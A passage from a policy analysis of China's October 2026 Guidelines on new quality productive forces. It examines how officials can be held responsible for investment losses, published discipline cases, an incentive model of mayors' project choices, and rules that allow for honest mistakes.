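| 800 million from the city's fund for 40% of the shares | None | Yes, if the fund follows its own investment rules |
| A hall without rent for five years | 200 | Doubtful. The financing vehicle may set its own rents, but the city may not use it to pass on a selective subsidy |
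| Loans from state-owned banks | None | Yes, if the banks decide for themselves and the city gives no guarantee |
| A refund of value-added tax | Depends on sales | No, unless national rules provide for it |

The fund's purchase includes no hidden gift, because the city and the company both pay 20 million yuan for each percentage point of the shares. The 2025 limits on new funds don't stop an existing fund from buying a stake. The city may not promise to repay its financing vehicle's loan for the hall, whatever the rent is.

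Excluding the tax refund, the city is putting in 2 billion yuan. The land discount and the grant most clearly break the rules as offered, and together they come to 400 million yuan, or 20% of the total. Including the free rent raises this to 30%. Most of what the city could lose is in the shares and the building, and it can lawfully pay for both.

Removing the illegal parts would still have some effect. With the land discount and the grant, the company risked 1.15 billion yuan of its own money. Without them it would risk 1.55 billion, about a third more, which might deter a company that doubted its own product. But if ten cities made lawful offers and ten companies accepted, the country would have the same ten plants and overcapacity. The competition rules protect companies from unfair treatment but include no test for how many factories China needs.

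The city's lawyers would probably look at the exception for technological progress. The ban on using the slogan "new quality productive forces" as a pretext matters most here, because a battery factory is easy to describe as one. A reviewer could ask what new technology the grant will pay for. If the factory will use the same machines as its competitors, there is none. The city has a serious case if the grant will pay for a trial line for a new type of cell and an open competition for research grants couldn't achieve the same.

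The city could also publish a grant scheme formally open to any battery maker that invests at least 5 billion yuan and starts production within three years, knowing that only one company is interested. The 2025 rules forbid unreasonable conditions that effectively determine the winner, but it is hard to prove that a condition was written for one company.

### First readings

Early commentators in the state media favoured the policy and said little about the threat of punishment. The Beijing economist Tian Yun told Tao and Ma that cooperation between government and market could help identify innovative projects across regions. Xi Junyang, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, stressed that the policy was not about abandoning traditional industries, and that AI could give them new life. This is consistent with the part of the warnings that Reuters left out.

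The article also reports fast growth in output, though this doesn't rule out overbuilding. Output of large high-tech manufacturers was 16.7% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 5.2% for industry as a whole, and production of industrial robots was up 34.6%.

On *焦点访谈* (2026), a current-affairs programme on the state broadcaster CCTV, the economist Huang Qunhui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that the government should guide development through plans but also know when to hold back. Guo Liyan praised the four principles for addressing both goals and problems, but she is deputy head of the NDRC's investment research institute, so her approval is not independent evidence. Wang Shengxiao of the Central Party School told Xinhua that seizing the opportunity required moving faster on technological self-reliance, which a mayor who wanted to build could take as permission.

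The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily took the warning about bubbles more seriously, but applied it to the stock market. In the 13 October commentary *新质生产力不应成为资本炒作噱头*, 管晶晶 (2026) objected to companies whose shares soared because of a faint connection to a fashionable technology. One was Gold Mantis (金螳螂), a building decorator that had worked on a commercial spaceport and fitted out offices for a Huawei data centre. After rumours in April of a huge airport contract in Vietnam, investors called it the first "space decoration" stock. Its shares rose by the daily limit 11 times, which at a limit of 10% would by itself nearly triple the price. The company had to announce repeatedly that it made no rockets or satellites and ran no computing business.

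The other example was Monalisa (蒙娜丽莎), a ceramic tile maker whose revenue had fallen for four years. In May investors began to treat it as an AI supplier because some chips use ceramic parts to carry away heat. The company said it had no income or profit from semiconductor materials.

These are convincing cases of speculation involving AI, but neither is the kind of bubble the NDRC official described. No city built a duplicate factory, and both companies publicly denied the rumours that had raised their share prices. The clause on major losses would be of little use here, because no official had invested public money based on the rumours.

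*高手解读政策，重点看这4个地方* (人神共奋, 2026), by a private fund manager writing under a pen name, was the most sceptical early reading of the Guidelines. It compared them with the five-year plan of March 2026. Unlike the Guidelines, the plan's passages on new quality productive forces had no warnings about bubbles, no ban on using the slogan as a pretext and no threat of punishment. The fund manager concluded that the leadership was touching the brake, but called this a marginal change rather than a change of direction.

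The comparison with the plan is useful, but it makes the warning about bubbles look new, when Xi had already given it in 2024. The threat of punishment at this level is the larger change. The fund manager also calls the warnings the longest passage in the document, but measure 6 alone is much longer.

This reading rests on an argument about incentives. When Beijing encourages an industry without setting limits that anyone can check, local governments do best by overinvesting, because they keep the benefit if the investment succeeds and can explain away the failure if it doesn't. 人神共奋 regards an ordinary "must not" as a soft constraint, but personal responsibility as a hard one because it changes these incentives. By the same reasoning, though, the new clause is softer than it looks, because it depends on the adjective "major", and the fund manager advises readers to trust nouns and numbers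 over adjectives.

If officials do take the threat seriously, they may stop investing altogether. The fund manager worries that people will reduce the clause to "whoever acts is responsible", and points to two provisions in measure 4 that could keep investment coming from other sources. One lets private companies lead major national research projects. The other introduces a new system of research reserves, which the article describes as money that a company sets aside for research before tax. At the standard 25% tax rate, a company with a profit of 100 million yuan that reserved 20 million would pay 5 million less tax that year. It would still be risking 15 million of its own, so it would have more reason to choose carefully than a mayor spending the city's money.

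The article also attributes part of a recent fall in technology shares to the new warnings, but gives no figures. Investors may well have sold for that reason, but they had other reasons to sell after such a long rise.

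## How officials can be held responsible, and what has been done since October 2026

The Guidelines do not create a procedure for holding anyone responsible for major losses, so investigators have to use older rules. Each of these rules covers only part of what a city does when it backs a company.

| Rules | What they cover | What can lead to a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Party disciplinary regulations, revised in 2023 | Party members | A "misplaced" view of political performance that causes relatively large losses, among many other offences |
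| Party accountability regulations, revised in 2019 | Party organisations and their leaders | Neglect of duty with serious consequences |
| Regulations on major administrative decisions, 2019 | Governments from county level up | A serious mistake made in breach of the procedure, or a harmful delay |
| Government investment regulations, 2019 | Building projects that use budget money | Skipping approvals or building without secured funds |
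| Regulations on sanctions for state-company managers, 2024 | Managers of state-owned companies | Breaking rules on decisions and investment, among other offences |
| Criminal Law | State personnel | Abuse of power or neglect of duty that causes major losses |

Party discipline covers the widest range of conduct. Penalties under the disciplinary regulations range from a warning to expulsion, and investigators need not show that the official broke any other rule. The regulations' threshold of "relatively large" losses (较大损失) is also lower than the Guidelines' threshold of "major" losses (重大损失). The Party could therefore already punish much of what the October clause describes, and the clause is mainly an instruction to investigators to use that power against rushes and blind investment.

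The regulations on major administrative decisions require a government to consult the public and experts, assess the risks, check that the decision is legal and discuss it collectively. If leaders break this procedure and cause a serious mistake with major losses, they remain responsible for life, even after they change jobs or retire. The same article covers leaders who do serious damage by putting off a necessary decision. Anyone who objected at the meeting can get a lighter penalty or none.

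These regulations list large public construction projects among the major decisions, but not the purchase of shares in a company. They also bind governments, although the Party often makes the real decision. Under revised rules that Xinhua published on 15 November 2026, a local Party committee decides its area's development strategy and has its positions turned into government orders through legal procedures. A mayor can therefore be formally responsible for a factory that the Party secretary wanted.

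The government investment regulations would not cover most of the money in the hypothetical battery project. The city's fund bought the shares and the city's financing vehicle borrowed for the factory hall, so neither was an ordinary building project paid for from the budget. The 2024 rules for state companies would apply to the vehicle's managers.

Some older rules do set a threshold for "major losses". Trial rules from 2018 for companies owned by the central government set it at 50 million yuan. For abuse of power and neglect of duty, a 2012 judicial interpretation set it at only 300,000 yuan. The losses from almost any failed factory would exceed that, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prove the abuse or neglect than the size of the loss.

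### One failed factory, from audit to court

Suppose the battery company goes bankrupt in the sixth year, after the city has put in 2 billion yuan. The city's shares are now worthless, the banks take the machines, and a buyer pays half of what the hall cost. The city recovers 400 million yuan and loses 1.6 billion.

Auditors are likely to be the first outsiders to investigate. They examine the economic decisions of Party secretaries, mayors and heads of state companies during their terms and when they leave. If they come in the fourth year, when the secretary moves to a new post, they may object to the discounted land and the special grant, but the books won't yet show a large loss. An audit in the seventh year would find one, but by then a different secretary would have to explain it.

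Someone then has to settle the amount of the loss. The former secretary can point out that the factory paid wages and taxes for three years, and that the new leaders sold the hall for too little. If the city had collected 300 million yuan in tax, the net loss would be 1.3 billion yuan. That is still far above any known threshold, so the argument would affect the severity of the penalty more than whether there is a case.

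Tracing the decision is harder, because there may have been four separate decisions. The Party standing committee backed the project, the city government approved the contract, the fund's investment committee bought the shares, and the financing vehicle's board agreed to build the hall. Investigators read the minutes to see who proposed the project, whether anyone asked who would buy the batteries, and who objected. A city's standing committee has nine to eleven members under the revised Party rules, and if they all voted in favour, each can say that the others did too.

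A city Party secretary normally answers to the provincial discipline commission, because the province controls the appointment. That commission shares its staff with the state supervisory commission, so the same investigators can handle both the Party penalty and dismissal from public office. They send the case to prosecutors only if they suspect a crime. The basic sentence for abuse of power is up to three years, or three to seven in especially serious cases. Cao Jiongfang, the Xiangtan secretary who left 33 projects unfinished, was sentenced to four and a half years for abuse of power.

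In the battery case, a prosecutor could use the land discount and the grant, since both broke a rule. If the city had made only lawful offers to an honest company, a prosecutor would have no such breach to cite, and Party discipline would probably be the only way to punish the secretary. Either way, the penalty would come at least seven years after the signing ceremony.

### The 2026 campaign on political performance

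On 5 February 2026 Xi gave instructions for a Party-wide campaign on the "correct view of political performance". 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2026 年 4 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a study pack for Party branches in one school of the Beijing Institute of Technology, reprints the instructions and 26 earlier passages from his speeches.

Xi explained the timing by saying that it was the first year of the new five-year plan and that local leadership teams were about to change. New leaders are the most likely to start showy projects, and in 2023 he had warned them against "changing tracks" just to leave a mark.

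The campaign consists of study, a search for problems and their correction. Xi wanted each Party organisation to list its own problems, identify the people responsible, and fix at once whatever it could. He told investigators to catch offenders in the act and publish typical cases. He also called for clearer rules on what officials may and may not do, and better methods of holding them to account.

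Two of his earlier statements resemble the October clause. In July 2025 he told the Party's finance and economics commission that authorities should promptly correct illegal investment attraction and local protectionism, and punish the worst cases. That December, at the annual Central Economic Work Conference, he demanded serious accountability for officials whose plans were unrealistic, raised targets at every level or scattered projects everywhere. This threat covered more cases than the one in the Guidelines because it did not depend on a loss. Local governments were drafting their five-year plans at the time, and most cities still included low-altitude flight in theirs.

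Some of the campaign's demands conflict. Officials must stop wasting money, but they must also not "ignore old accounts", that is, refuse to honour a predecessor's promises. If a new secretary inherits a contract to pay the battery company another 100 million yuan and can see that the company is failing, paying would waste the money, but refusing would look like ignoring an old account. The secretary's safest course is to pay and leave the decision on closing the factory to a successor.

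The campaign was also very broad. Research staff at the university school had to study the same speeches as mayors who had land and funds to hand out, although Xi had warned against giving everyone identical instructions. He also kept asking for more technology. On 5 March 2026 he told Jiangsu's delegates to the legislature that their province should be a leader in new quality productive forces. In the same speech, he told them to take the campaign seriously.

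### Eight published cases

The Party's central discipline commission issued a notice on stricter accountability for violations of the correct view of political performance. On 15 June 2026, Xinhua published five cases from the commission's general office. A second notice followed on 28 June, this time issued jointly with the campaign's central task force. The text, carried by the news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), criticised three places but named no officials.

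| Official or place | What went wrong | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Huashan, Wen'an county, Hebei | Began several housing clearances at once without enough money and pushed through an illegal tourist site | None |
| Wang Chengbing, Jinxi county, Jiangxi | Brought in polluting chemical companies and shielded them from inspectors | None |
| Long Yong, a district of Panzhihua, Sichuan | Subsidised industrial clusters without studying them first | Billions of yuan in signed deals, of which less than 7% materialised |
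| Yang Tiancai, Xingbin district, Guangxi | Greatly increased the district's debt and built a park without land approval | None |
| Liu Xuewu, Inner Mongolia's state transport company | Lent money disguised as trade in coal and other goods | None |
| Nanning, Guangxi | Invented fiscal revenue | 2.83 billion yuan |
| A new district of Jiuquan, Gansu | Obtained national bond money by deception | 55.95 million yuan |
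| Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou | Added hidden debt after the government had banned it | 738 million yuan |

None of these cases concerned AI or chips. Long's case is the closest to the failures the Guidelines describe. Between 2013 and 2021, first as district head and then as district Party secretary, Long decided to develop vanadium-titanium casting, related new materials and rehabilitation equipment. According to the notice, Long did no prior research, consulted no experts and did not properly listen to colleagues. Some production lines stopped as soon as they were finished, because the projects went against national policy.

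Two of the three industries failed even though they suited local conditions: Panzhihua has some of China's largest deposits of vanadium and titanium. The notice also blames Long for paying subsidies without checking first, but does not say how much was paid.

The Party expelled all five officials and sent their cases to prosecutors. Each had also committed "other serious violations of discipline and law", which the notice doesn't describe, so the cases don't show what the penalty for wasting money alone would have been. A mayor who has taken no bribes may conclude that wasting money carries little risk.

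The punishments also came late. Ren, Wang and Long had all moved to higher posts before they were punished, and Long had become a deputy mayor of Panzhihua. The notice adds that the authorities cancelled Yang's and Liu's benefits, wording generally used for officials who have already retired.

The second notice shows how easily the figures that superiors rely on can mislead them. In Nanning, the city had given 15 plots of land free to three of its own companies, and officials altered the papers to show prices of up to 500 million yuan. The companies paid, and the city recorded the money as revenue, then returned it as compensation for land clearance. Officials repeated this cycle as many as 18 times for a single plot.

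Xiaoshan falsely reported in December 2024 that two financing vehicles had cleared their hidden debt and left the official list, so the steep fall in the number of listed vehicles includes at least two false exits. Jiuquan described a landscaping scheme as flood drainage and pollution control. It spent 38.16 million yuan on planted islands, viewing platforms and other scenery, which obstructed the floodwater.

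In July 2017, Xi threatened to hold officials responsible for life for local government debt, so borrowing since then offers a rough test of whether such threats work. Yang's district greatly increased its debt between 2017 and 2020, and Xiaoshan was still adding hidden debt after March 2023. These two cases show that some officials kept borrowing for years after the threat, in one of China's richest cities as well as in a poor district, but they can't show how many others held back.

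### Why the threat may stop the wrong projects

An example with invented numbers helps explain both reactions. A mayor values a promotion at 100 points and would lose 200 points from a serious penalty. If the penalty would come ten years later, the mayor counts it as a loss of only 100 points, because the mayor may have retired by then.

The mayor can back one of two projects. The first is a battery factory copied from a neighbouring city. It looks impressive and raises the mayor's chance of promotion by 20 percentage points, but it has a 50% chance of failing. The second is a small trial line for a new kind of battery cell. It has an 80% chance of failing but would be very valuable to the country if it worked. Few superiors will notice it, so it raises the chance of promotion by only 5 percentage points.

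| | Copied factory | Trial line |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the mayor from signing | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 80% |
| Expected penalty if investigators punish one failure in ten | 5 | 8 |
| Share of failures they must punish before the mayor refuses | 40% | 6.25% |

If investigators punish between 6.25% and 40% of failures, the mayor builds the copied factory and refuses the trial line. A moderately strict campaign would therefore stop the experiments without stopping the duplication.

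If the penalty came at once and at the full 200 points, investigators would need to punish only 20% of failed factories to deter the mayor, half as many as before. But punishing about 3% of failed trial lines, also half the earlier share, would then be enough to deter the mayor from trials. Faster punishment therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Investigators also have to punish failed factories more often than failed trials. If they punished half of the failed factories and one in fifty of the failed trials, the mayor would reject the factory and accept the trial, even with a ten-year delay.

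Research on China's anti-corruption drive suggests that fear makes officials do less. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Erik Wang (2022) found that investigations led local officials to propose less land development. Bribes are common in land development, so some of the projects they did not propose may have been bad ones. The study is also about corruption, and officials may react differently to a rule about losses, which an honest person can break by accident.

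The leadership knows about this risk. On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee adopted a decision on Party discipline, which Xinhua published three days later. The decision lists officials' faults, including a skewed view of political performance and a failure to take responsibility and act.

### Allowance for honest mistakes

Chinese officials call the remedy "fault tolerance" (容错). In 2016 Xi drew three distinctions that later rules have repeated. He said superiors should separate mistakes made through inexperience in reform from deliberate violations; experiments where no clear limits exist from acts that rules already forbid; and unintended errors made while promoting development from abuses for private gain.

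The Party accountability regulations turned this into an exemption in 2019. Investigators may spare or go easier on officials who made such mistakes, who clearly opposed a bad decision, or who did their duty but suffered a loss they could hardly have foreseen. Under these rules, Hefei's officials would have had a good defence if CXMT had collapsed in 2025, provided they had studied the memory market before investing. It would have been hard to defend the officials who let Hongxin in, because they could have exposed its founder by making a telephone call.

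The rule for state investment funds is more specific. The State Council's guidance of January 2025 told supervisors to accept normal investment risk and not to judge a fund simply by one project or one year's results. Under this guidance, the managers of the hypothetical fund that lost money on 12 of its 20 start-ups but made 300 million yuan overall would not be held responsible for those losses. Some places have gone further and published acceptable loss rates. Chengdu's high-tech zone set rates from 30% for funds that buy established companies to 80% for funds that back the youngest ones.

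A manager can rely on a published loss rate before investing, but not on the general exemption, because an official learns whether a mistake was honest only after the money is gone, and from the people investigating it. The exemption's categories are also loose enough to protect the wrong project. A mayor who copied a battery factory can say that it was an unintended error in the service of development. A reviewer could ask what the city would have learned if the project had failed. It would learn from a failed trial line that a particular battery cell doesn't work, but from the failure of a tenth identical factory it would learn only that there were already too many.

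The clause in the Guidelines has no such exception. Lawyers would probably read it together with the older exemptions, but a cautious official will notice that the threat is newer and comes from a higher authority.

### What the planners did next

On the day the Guidelines came out, an NDRC official told regions to use the campaign to correct rushes and the blind launch of near-identical industrial projects, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *全面实施“人工智能+”！这份关于新质生产力的《意见》印发* (2026). The official called carrying out the Guidelines a major political task, but also warned against absolute, one-size-fits-all measures. A province that responded by banning all new robot projects would be going against that warning.

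Ren Zhongbao, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said at the press conference on 20 October that the NDRC would check provincial plans for future and emerging pillar industries against the national ones. Provincial planners would have to do the same for city and county plans, and would be responsible for controlling what those plans contained, as 郭 reports.

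The stricter control applies to the separate plans that governments write for particular industries. The 257 mentions of low-altitude flight are in the cities' general five-year plans, which were already public. The control could still matter because industry plans are more closely tied to actual projects and money. If each of 15 cities in a province wants an aircraft park, the province's planners can see all 15 drafts, which no single mayor can.

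Provinces may not want to refuse many of their cities' drafts, however. A province gains from the factories its cities attract, even if the country has too many. Its planners also have little standing to call hydrogen a fad when nearly every province has it in its own plan. Ren asked every government to show that it had the right conditions for an industry, but did not announce a test that drafts would have to pass.

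Ren was more specific about individual projects, but only in the hydrogen industry. Under its scheme for the overheated parts of that industry, the NDRC would weigh national strategic needs, how mature the technology is, and whether a place has the necessary resources. Some places would then work on core technology, some would demonstrate the production of hydrogen with renewable power, and others would find uses for hydrogen. Neither 郭 nor 祝 reports which parts of the industry Ren considered overheated.

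The scheme was still in preparation in October. If it produces a list of approved sites, it will limit investment more directly than the threat of blame, because a bank can check a list before it lends. But it would cover only major projects, and a city could divide a large plant into several small ones to avoid it. A list also shifts the risk of error to Beijing. If the NDRC chooses the wrong technology for hydrogen, every approved site may repeat the mistake, and it is unclear who would be held responsible for the loss.

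Ren's third subject was support policies. He said the NDRC would hold local governments to the existing red lines and vary its support by region. Big research centres would get support for original innovation and new industries, while the north-east and central China would get it for modernising the industries they already have. He did not say how much support there would be. This approach could reduce copying without punishing anyone, by making it more rewarding for a steel city to improve its steelworks than to start making robots.

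A full case under the October clause could hardly have finished by early December 2026, because establishing a loss and tracing the decision behind it takes a long time. Discipline inspectors can act sooner. Under their June notice, they are to remind and correct officials at the first signs of a problem. The next general statement of economic policy normally comes from the Central Economic Work Conference in December.

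The revised rules on local Party committees may matter more for whether officials are still in office when their investments fail. A newly elected secretary should generally serve the full five-year term, and superiors may normally replace or move no more than half of a standing committee during a term. Even so, a secretary who signed the battery contract in the first year and served the full term would have left office before the bankruptcy in the sixth.
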